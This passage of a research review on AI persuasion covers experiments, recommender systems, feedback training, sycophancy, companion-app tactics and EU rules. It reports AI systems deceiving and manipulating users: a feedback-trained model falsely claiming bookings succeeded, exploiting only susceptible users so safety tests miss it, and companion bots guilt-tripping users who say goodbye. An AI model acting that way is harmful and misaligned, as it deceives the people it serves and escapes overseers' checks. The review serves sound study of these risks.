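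| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

If pay were proportional to correct answers, bad advice from Claude would have reduced quiz takers' earnings by about 22% compared with working alone, and bad advice from humans would have reduced them by 11%. Good advice would have raised earnings by 17% with Claude and 11% with humans. With an even mix of good and bad advice, quiz takers would have earned as much with a human persuader as they would alone, and slightly less with Claude.

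The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no particular expertise, so they were closer to the ordinary people in the debate contest than to the canvassers. The result also depends on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek V3 misled people significantly more often than the earlier human persuaders had, but was not significantly better at steering them to correct answers.

### What makes the AI persuasive

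*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, is the largest study of why AI persuades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and how much the models knew about each person.

One kind of training used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift people's opinions. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one. Like the adversary in the reward games, the reward model learned from records of human responses, without a theory of why a reply worked.

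| What the researchers changed | Added effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

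Reward modelling made a small model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need the largest models. Personalisation mattered least, and no method of personalising raised the effect by more than 1 point. Some versions gave the model people's age, politics and initial reasons for their opinion. If an AI system can find individual weaknesses, this information should help it do so.

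The successful methods all made the models state more facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Persuasiveness also rose with the number of claims in the debate contest, where the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, human and AI, and once the researchers adjusted for claims, the AI had no significant advantage. This is still a correlation. Slowing the AI down also made it write less and reply later, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

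Claude used more words like "definitely" and "absolutely" than people did, so Liu and co-authors suspected that sounding certain helped it persuade. In the debate contest, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won, so certainty is unlikely to explain AI's persuasiveness in general.

When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. About 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have increased persuasion, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

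People were bad at spotting the errors. In the debate contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Behavioural economics or good arguments?

In the experiments on opinions, AI seems to persuade much more through fluent, abundant argument than through skill in behavioural economics. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, some psychological strategies did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal stories. A model that gives people accurate reasons they can weigh is engaging in what Susser and colleagues call rational persuasion. If three in ten of its claims are false, the model is doing something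 worse, but it still isn't exploiting present bias or loss aversion.

The number of claims may be an exception. The researchers can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular person. But people might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, without weighing its contents. The AI would then be exploiting a mental shortcut, which it could do without any knowledge of the shortcut.

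Behavioural techniques mattered more for actions than for opinions. The second petition experiment gave the AI eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue, the best strategy for changing opinions, was the worst for collecting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, building up from small commitments by 20.6, and combining all the techniques by 23.7. The combined strategy's 7.5-point advantage over facts is worthwhile, but facts alone achieved about two-thirds of its effect.

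These techniques mostly worked on people who already sympathised with the cause, much as nudges work better when people already want the option. The researchers also gave the AI system the techniques in its instructions, and no human persuaders took part. So the experiment shows that an AI system can apply behavioural science, but not that it does so better than a person with the same instructions.

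The donation contest offers a hint that it might. Claude was told to explain what donations achieve, yet people felt it had done more than the canvassers to help them plan their giving and build their commitment. But they rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had influenced them, so they may just have been reporting that it had convinced them.

### The case for a low ceiling

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are harder to fool than most of us assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. On this view, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and a more eloquent machine would face the same checks.

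Evidence from political campaigns gives this some support. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an analysis of 59 randomised experiments in which political advertisements had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that AI didn't beat human material. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher won about equal support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state tuition fees. In the second, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and did slightly worse on one measure.

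This result is important because professional teams make advertisements, while even a champion debater has to improvise. But the chatbots were at a disadvantage. They ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and they were instructed, based on research into canvassing, to listen, show vulnerability and build rapport. The 2025 study found that this approach works relatively badly for AI. They also wrote only about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation, less than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single message. If chatbots persuade through the volume of information they provide, the ones Chen and co-authors tested lacked most of their advantage.

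Other experiments suggest that conversation can be more persuasive than one-way messages. In the 2025 study, talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This shift is smaller than the 13 points for policies, which isn't surprising because voters tend to have firm views of presidential candidates.

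The quiz also provided direct evidence of vigilance. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each later question. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, and 60.5% afterwards. Rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer made no such difference.

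But this defence works only if people can recognise a mistake. Quiz takers often knew the answer already, since they got 70% right without help. Few people can check 37 claims about housing policy in 14 minutes. A seller who tells the truth about everything except one fee may never make a customer suspicious.

Knowing that the persuader is an AI doesn't seem to help people resist it much either. Chen and co-authors' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. AIhub describes a study in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the arguments came from a human expert, which suggests that the arguments mattered more than their source. People may care more about the persuader's aims, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

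### How long the effects last

Most of the effect on opinions wears off within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Chen and co-authors found that about 57% of their chatbot's effect, and almost the same share of the video's effect, remained after five weeks.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people who had taken part in the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

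This is reassuring about elections if the conversation takes place long before the vote, but less so about contracts. A chatbot selling a gym membership or a subscription only has to be convincing until the customer signs up, because automatic renewal and inertia can then keep the payments coming. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effects last longer, as regular letters did for household energy use.

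### Whether people would have these conversations

All these participants were paid, and few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes listening to a chatbot argue about policy. Chen and co-authors estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. But they concluded that campaigns could expand their traditional methods much more easily than they could find large numbers of people willing to chat.

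Some evidence suggests that people don't mind these conversations. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. They had signed up for a survey, though, and may have felt they ought to finish it.

Companies whose customers already use a chatbot have less trouble getting their attention. For example, a newspaper doesn't have to persuade a reader to talk to its customer-service bot if she has to use it to cancel her subscription.

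## What training and deployed products show

The hidden-goal assistants pushed particular options because researchers had told them to. A newspaper's customer-service bot could learn to steer readers even if the newspaper never told it to. If its training reward depends on what readers do, and its replies can change what they do, then influencing readers is one way to earn more reward.

### Changing the user to earn reward

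A recommender system, the program that picks what people see on a video site, is the simplest example. Suppose a viewer would watch a cooking video for 10 minutes and an angry political clip for 8. If she watches a political clip on Monday, she comes to like them more, so on Tuesday she would watch another for 15 minutes but a cooking video for only 6. The site rewards the recommender for every minute she watches.

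| Monday | Tuesday | Minutes on Monday | Minutes on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Cooking | Politics | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Politics | Cooking | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Politics | Politics | 8 | 15 | 23 |

A recommender that maximises each day's viewing separately shows cooking on both days and gets 20 minutes of viewing in total. One that maximises the two-day total gives up 2 minutes on Monday to gain 5 on Tuesday. It can learn to do this just by trying all four sequences on enough viewers and repeating the one that produces the most viewing, without being told to change her tastes or having a concept of taste.

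*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this incentive in simulations. It gives two reasons why some tastes might be more profitable than others. A site may have more material to satisfy them, or people with strong tastes may watch more than people with mild ones.

The researchers measure a recommender's influence by comparing how well its choices suit the user's actual tastes with how well they would have suited her if her tastes had changed only in ways that seem safe. The crudest version assumes that her tastes shouldn't change at all. With her original tastes, the viewer would have watched the two political clips for 8 minutes each, or 16 in total. She actually watched for 23, so the change in her tastes added 7 minutes. If the site subtracted these 7 minutes from the recommender's reward, two days of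 politics would earn only 16, and two days of cooking would be the best choice again.

But people's tastes also change by themselves. If an election would have led her to watch 13 minutes of politics on Tuesday anyway, only 2 minutes should count against the recommender. To account for such changes, Carroll and colleagues estimate how people's tastes would develop if the site showed them items at random. They accept that their method will also penalise some harmless changes.

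In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the user's next choice had a weaker version of the same effect, so making a system short-sighted doesn't fully solve the problem. On their measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty for shifting tastes.

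The simulated users' tastes changed according to a formula from earlier research, so these figures are weak evidence about real sites. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have on people's preferences. Their solution relies on a model trained on past records to forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes, and a company could misuse the same model to find the most profitable change.

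A system that sets a personal price for each customer would have a similar incentive. Offering a discount to someone who has abandoned her online basket might win a sale today, but it teaches her to abandon the next one. A system rewarded for today's sales would offer the discount, while one rewarded for sales over a year might withhold it so that she learns not to wait for discounts.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

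Many chatbots let users give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These ratings are free for the company to collect, which makes them tempting to train on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this training does if some users approve of replies that are bad for them.

They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each conversation. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

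In one setting, the model learned to encourage users who said they were tempted by things like drugs or theft, because they approved when it did. In another, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see this. Since they disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. When they asked about politics, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. These behaviours emerged within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family developed similar ones.

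Even if most users disapprove of harmful replies, a system can get more thumbs up by sending such replies only to susceptible users. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users are independent and 20 are susceptible. Sensible advice gets a thumbs up from 80% of the independent users and 40% of the susceptible ones. Harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of the independent users and 90% of the susceptible ones. Giving everyone sensible advice produces 784 + 8 = 792 thumbs up, and giving everyone harmful encouragement produces only 98 + 18 = 116. Giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and sensible advice to the rest produces 784 + 18 = 802.

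The system would gain from targeting susceptible users, however few there were, provided it could identify them accurately enough. Encouraging a susceptible user raises the chance of a thumbs up by 50 percentage points, and encouraging an independent user by mistake lowers it by 70, so the system gains on average whenever the probability that a user is susceptible is above about 58%.

Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting when they made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting susceptible. The trained model encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave the others appropriate advice. It recognised the susceptible users from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it could still tell the two groups apart when the notes didn't say that anyone was gullible. It learned to single out the users it could exploit even though nobody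 had given it a theory of naivety like Heidhues and Koszegi's.

Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when three-quarters of the data were safety examples.

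The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking tool was broken, and so is less likely to complain than one who reaches the airport without a ticket.

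The researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit such weaknesses, but not how many real people have them or how common such exploitation would be in practice. Real people might also reveal less about themselves, or stop trusting the chatbot after one bad experience. Williams and colleagues call the setting with the undecided users unrealistic because it assumed that those who went ahead with something harmful would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. But they argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies.

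### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Some evidence about real users comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" people, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act in ways that don't fit their values.

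| Category | What could happen | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The AI's values replace the user's own | The user trusts only the AI on moral questions |
| Action distortion potential | The user acts in ways that don't fit their values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

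Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of about 1 in 6,000 for action distortion, and the rate for value judgements was in between. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

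Rates were much higher in personal conversations. Including moderate cases, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least one kind of potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

None of these rates measures manipulation. "Potential" means only that the situation leaves room for harm. The researchers compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls what patients can take and much of what they know about their illness, but may use this power entirely for the patients' benefit. The classification also doesn't depend on whether Claude was pursuing any aim. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily with what people already believed, and rarely by making things up. People usually asked for its verdicts on their partners, or for messages to send them, and seldom objected to the answers,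 so any steering towards a particular conclusion often came from the user.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, people had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message later have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

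All these figures depend on a language model's ratings, which were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on those that humans rated severe.

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which partly tests the assumption behind the training simulations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief were also more likely to get one, presumably because those people didn't know the belief was false. Conversations in which people had acted against their values were less likely to, as one would expect if many of them regretted it.

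A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore risk rewarding some harmful replies. But companies also use preference models, which learn from human judgements to score a chatbot's replies. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. Giving the model more replies to choose from didn't make its picks much more or less disempowering.

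The main weakness of such logs is that they rarely show what someone would have done without the AI's advice. Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative, gets a confident yes and leaves him. She might have left him anyway, because she had already made up her mind or because talking to her sister would have led her to the same conclusion. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell what happened next. To find out whether agreeable advice changes decisions, they would have needed a comparison group that faced the same decisions without it.

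### Agreeable advice and economic choices

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing $3 with a stranger. For each decision, people first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either ordinary instructions or an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

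Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. This might be expected to push people further in that direction, and 82% of 249 researchers surveyed predicted that those leaning towards giving the stranger a lot and those leaning towards giving little would move apart.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved the two sides closer together. Among people who decided alone, the two sides' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. On questions with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have often already thought of the reasons for their own leaning, so they learn more from the minority of considerations against it.

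The extra instruction raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and most of the benefit disappeared. The gap was then only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than among people who decided alone, which could easily be chance. So sycophancy affected decisions mainly by cancelling out the effect of useful advice. Similarly, part of the harm in the experiments with hidden-goal assistants was that people missed out on good advice.

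People didn't seem to want more flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though the evidence for this last difference is weak. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude, which may seem to conflict with this, came from people in very different situations. Someone who wants to hear that her boyfriend is to blame may value agreement more than someone working out a stranger's taxes. The Claude ratings also came only from people who chose to leave one, whereas the experiment asked everyone.

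The result is somewhat reassuring about ordinary advice, but much less so about advice from a seller. A seller wants every customer to favour the same product, while an agreeable chatbot supports whatever the user already favours. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions involving people's identity or self-image.

### When users say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have a more obvious reason to influence their users. Many make money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, all of which bring in more if people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what the chatbots do when someone tries to leave.

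The researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot, followed by one of the researchers' goodbye messages. The researchers did this 200 times per app, then judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They counted a reply as manipulative if it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something worth staying for or ignored the goodbye.

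Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but it was simulated users who said goodbye to the real apps. Separate records show that real users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

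The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
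|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline claim that manipulative replies raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, and some were angry. People who were told there was one more thing to say mostly stayed out of curiosity. In a follow-up experiment, this reply made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy continuing any more than a neutral goodbye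 did. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because the neutral reply was a complete goodbye that needed no answer. Most people would also answer a harmless question, such as what they were doing that evening. To isolate the effect of manipulation, the researchers would also have needed to test a reply that asked a friendly question.

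Even so, the results suggest that users' reactions won't reliably deter companies from these tactics. The clingy and threatening replies made people much more likely to say they would leave the app. But the most effective reply, the promise of one more thing, made no significant difference to how likely people were to say this, so a company that tested all six replies on its users would probably keep that one.

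### Whose objective it is

The claim that such results show the chatbots "want" to keep people talking is ambiguous, because "want" could refer to three different things. A company's objective is what its managers are trying to achieve, such as more revenue. A training objective is whatever the training process rewards, such as a thumbs up. A system has a goal of its own, in the sense that matters here, if it works towards some outcome even when its instructions and its training reward no longer favour that outcome.

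The companion apps' replies fit the companies' objectives, but the audit can't show what caused them. The companies may have told the chatbots to discourage goodbyes, or rewarded them in training for long conversations. On three of the apps, though, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and at least on Character.ai, users create the characters. Some may have been clingy because somebody wrote them that way, without the company intending it. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the contrast with Flourish to Flourish's focus on wellbeing instead of retention, which is plausible, but the apps may also run on different models.

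A training objective can also work against the company's interests. A travel firm doesn't want a chatbot that invents bookings, because its customers will find out and demand their money back. In the simulation, the model learned to invent them anyway, because the user gave a rating before discovering that the booking didn't exist. This could happen whenever a company measures success too early, as in a short test of automatic renewal.

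There is much less evidence that any of these systems had goals of their own. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. Sometimes it also wrote that it should manipulate or deceive the user for their own benefit. The researchers warn that these notes, which look like signs of intent, may not reflect how the model reached its reply. They think training may have taught it to find justifications for whatever had earned approval. The model's harmful habits also often carried over to settings it hadn't trained in, which could mean that it had learned to seek approval in general, or just to agree with people.

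An investigator should look in different places depending on whether steering comes from a company's instructions or from training. A chatbot company that sells advertising could instruct its chatbot to promote sponsored products, as the researchers did in the sponsored-book experiment. An investigator could find this by reading the chatbot's instructions. The company could also reward the chatbot in training when users click on advertisements, without mentioning any product. The investigator would then have to examine what the company rewarded and how the chatbot treats different users.

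## What protects people

Shoppers can't read a chatbot's instructions or find out what its training rewarded, but since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Telling them protects them only if it changes what they do, and many studies measure only whether it changes what they think of the chatbot.

### Labels, warnings and stated intentions

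In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr report testing this kind of notice on 1,500 UK adults in the week before the rule took effect. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both marked "AI-generated". A third saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim.

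The chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by 6.3 points with the instructions. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% could recall it, but they learned almost nothing new from it, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% thought they remembered one.

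People who read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative and silently argued against the chatbot more. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they didn't resist by leaving early. The experiment can't show whether learning the chatbot's aim, its method or the order to hide the aim made the difference. It tested policies chosen because AI had already changed people's minds about them. It also measured opinions, and people may respond differently when they are buying something.

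Disclosure also protects people only if a company is truthful about the instructions it gives its chatbot, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company might have no instructions to disclose if its chatbot learned to promote a product because training rewarded sales.

Warnings about how a chatbot behaves have worked less well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested several warnings on people who received flattering advice. A plain AI label changed neither what people thought of the system nor how much its advice influenced them. Detailed warnings about sycophancy changed what people thought of the system but did not reliably reduce its influence. One suggested reason is that flattery works by making people feel understood, which a warning doesn't change. A warning may also make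 people wrongly believe they understand the system, and so rely on it more.

Research on other AI content has had similar results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to users' bodily signals, notes that disclosure often changes how people rate AI-generated content more readily than it changes what they select or share.

### When the advice is the advertisement

On a search page, a shopper can skip the results marked as advertisements. A chatbot might tell her that a sponsored novel would suit her because she likes slow mysteries. This advice may be true and useful, but it is also the advertisement, so she can't skip the advertisement without missing the advice.

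This may be why labels made so little difference in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. To correct for the promotion, a reader would need to know what the chatbot would have said about every book, sponsored or not, if nobody had paid.

A label on misleading advice can at best lead people to ignore the advice. In the Bayreuth savings experiment, if everyone had ignored the misleading advice, the share who chose the better provider would have risen from 34% to 64%, the same as among people who got no advice. That is still below the 87% among people who got good advice.

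### Training, time and a second opinion

The Behavioural Insights Team recommends teaching people to recognise how AI influences them, for example by pointing out that a chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong. Showing people the chatbot's instructions worked, which gives this some support. But people saw those instructions just before using the one chatbot they described, while a course has to prepare people for chatbots they haven't used yet.

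A course may also teach people to spot the wrong tactics. In the political experiments, chatbots persuaded people mainly by stating many facts, and in the book experiment they praised the sponsored books and played down the others. Someone trained to spot false urgency and guilt trips could miss both tactics. None of the experiments with assistants that had hidden goals compared the choices of trained and untrained people, so they can't show how much training would help.

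Training could do harm if it made people distrust all advice. Suppose the savings results held generally. People who trusted every chatbot would choose the better provider 87% of the time if no chatbots gave misleading advice, and 34% of the time if all of them did. People who ignored every chatbot would choose it 64% of the time, so ignoring them all would be better only if more than 43% gave misleading advice. A trial of training should therefore include honest advisers as well as dishonest ones.

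Another protection is time to reconsider. EU law gives people 14 days to cancel an online purchase, with exceptions. When Salvi and colleagues told readers which books were sponsored, about one in seven of those who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive chatbot changed their minds. This probably overstates what a cooling-off period would achieve, because the researchers explained the whole experiment and readers could switch to the dollar immediately, whereas a real buyer might never learn that anyone had steered her.

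The buyer would also have to return the purchase, and if she is present-biased, she may keep putting this off until the return period ends. Two weeks may also be too short for persuasion to wear off, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions lasted at least a month. A rule that cancelled unconfirmed sales would work better against inertia, though it would also cancel some purchases that people wanted but forgot to confirm.

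A second AI adviser, working for the user, could give the honest advice that a label can't. It might compare the total fees of two savings plans, or look up the books that the shop's chatbot had dismissed. But people in the savings experiment heard from only one chatbot, so we don't know what they would do if two disagreed. If they ignored both and decided for themselves, we might expect about 64% to choose well, so the second adviser would only have cancelled out the harm done by the first.

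The second adviser must also be independent. If it earns commission, it is also selling to the user. If it reads only the seller's product pages, it may repeat the seller's claims. Sellers can also influence AI agents through how they present products. The adviser would be more useful if it had its own sources and the user paid for it, but people with little money, who can least afford a bad purchase, would be less likely to have one.

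### Separating advice from sales

A company could separate selling from advice rather than rely on people to resist a persuasive chatbot. One system would sell the top places in a list, and another, with no data on who had paid, would describe the products and answer questions.

The book experiment came close to testing this. When the chatbot described all books neutrally instead of trying to persuade readers, the share who chose a sponsored book fell by 34 percentage points, even with sponsored books at the top of the list. That was six times the fall with warnings and labels. However, the neutral chatbot was following instructions, and the experiment didn't test whether a company could maintain the separation under pressure to sell more.

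The separation would have to extend to training, because an adviser that never sees the list of sponsors could still learn to favour them if its reward depended on the shop's revenue. Companies are unlikely to adopt this separation voluntarily, because the persuasive chatbot sold more than twice as many sponsored books.

### Testing before release

Developers can test how likely a model is to try to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, as Google DeepMind (2026) does. The Behavioural Insights Team also proposes "red teaming" for persuasion, in which testers look for ways a system could manipulate users, gradually change their preferences or make them dependent on it.

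Testers who average results across ordinary users can miss a system that exploits only a few of them, as Williams and colleagues' model did when 2% of its simulated users were susceptible. A random sample of 50 users from such a population would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no susceptible users. Testers should therefore include many people, or simulated people, with known vulnerabilities and report the results for this group separately.

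A test before release also covers only the model as it was at the time. A shop can later add its own instructions, connect the model to customers' records or train it on sales. Monitoring after release can detect these changes, but the company may be the only one with the records needed to do it. An audit of users' choices, like the one proposed for reward games, would have the same problem.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

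In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany (2025) proposes "datarails", legal limits on what AI systems may learn from. Lawmakers would ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including work on framing, loss aversion, present bias and anchoring. Skladany argues that rules about a chatbot's output are nearly impossible to meet, because they have to prevent every disturbing reply. A model that had never learned about a human weakness would presumably be less able to exploit it.

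The proposal would also remove knowledge that helps people. A tutor that understands procrastination can break an essay into short tasks with early deadlines, and a health service can use the same knowledge to help patients take their medicine. The Behavioural Insights Team wants models to learn more behavioural science, because models tend to predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. An adviser that makes this mistake might recommend a loan with a harsh late fee because it assumes the borrower will pay on time.

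Detecting manipulation takes the same knowledge as manipulating people. The language model that checked replies in Google DeepMind's experiment would have checked them poorly if it had known nothing about appeals to guilt. Lawmakers could exempt models used for research and protection from any limits on this knowledge, but someone could still misuse or steal those models.

The ban might also fail to stop manipulation. The adversary in the reward games learned from records of people's clicks how to steer them, without training on any psychology. Williams and colleagues' model learned from users' approval which of them to exploit. Novels, advertisements and sales emails show how people respond to fear, flattery and deadlines. A company could also put a summary of the banned research in its chatbot's instructions.

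The research may still make a difference. Researchers could test this by training two models that are identical except that one never sees the banned material, giving both the same hidden goal and comparing what people choose. Until then, limits on using customers' records to find their weaknesses look more promising, because sellers can use those records to work out whom to exploit and when.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

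Two bans in Article 5(1) of the AI Act apply directly to manipulation. They took effect in February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A ban applies only when all of its elements are present.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
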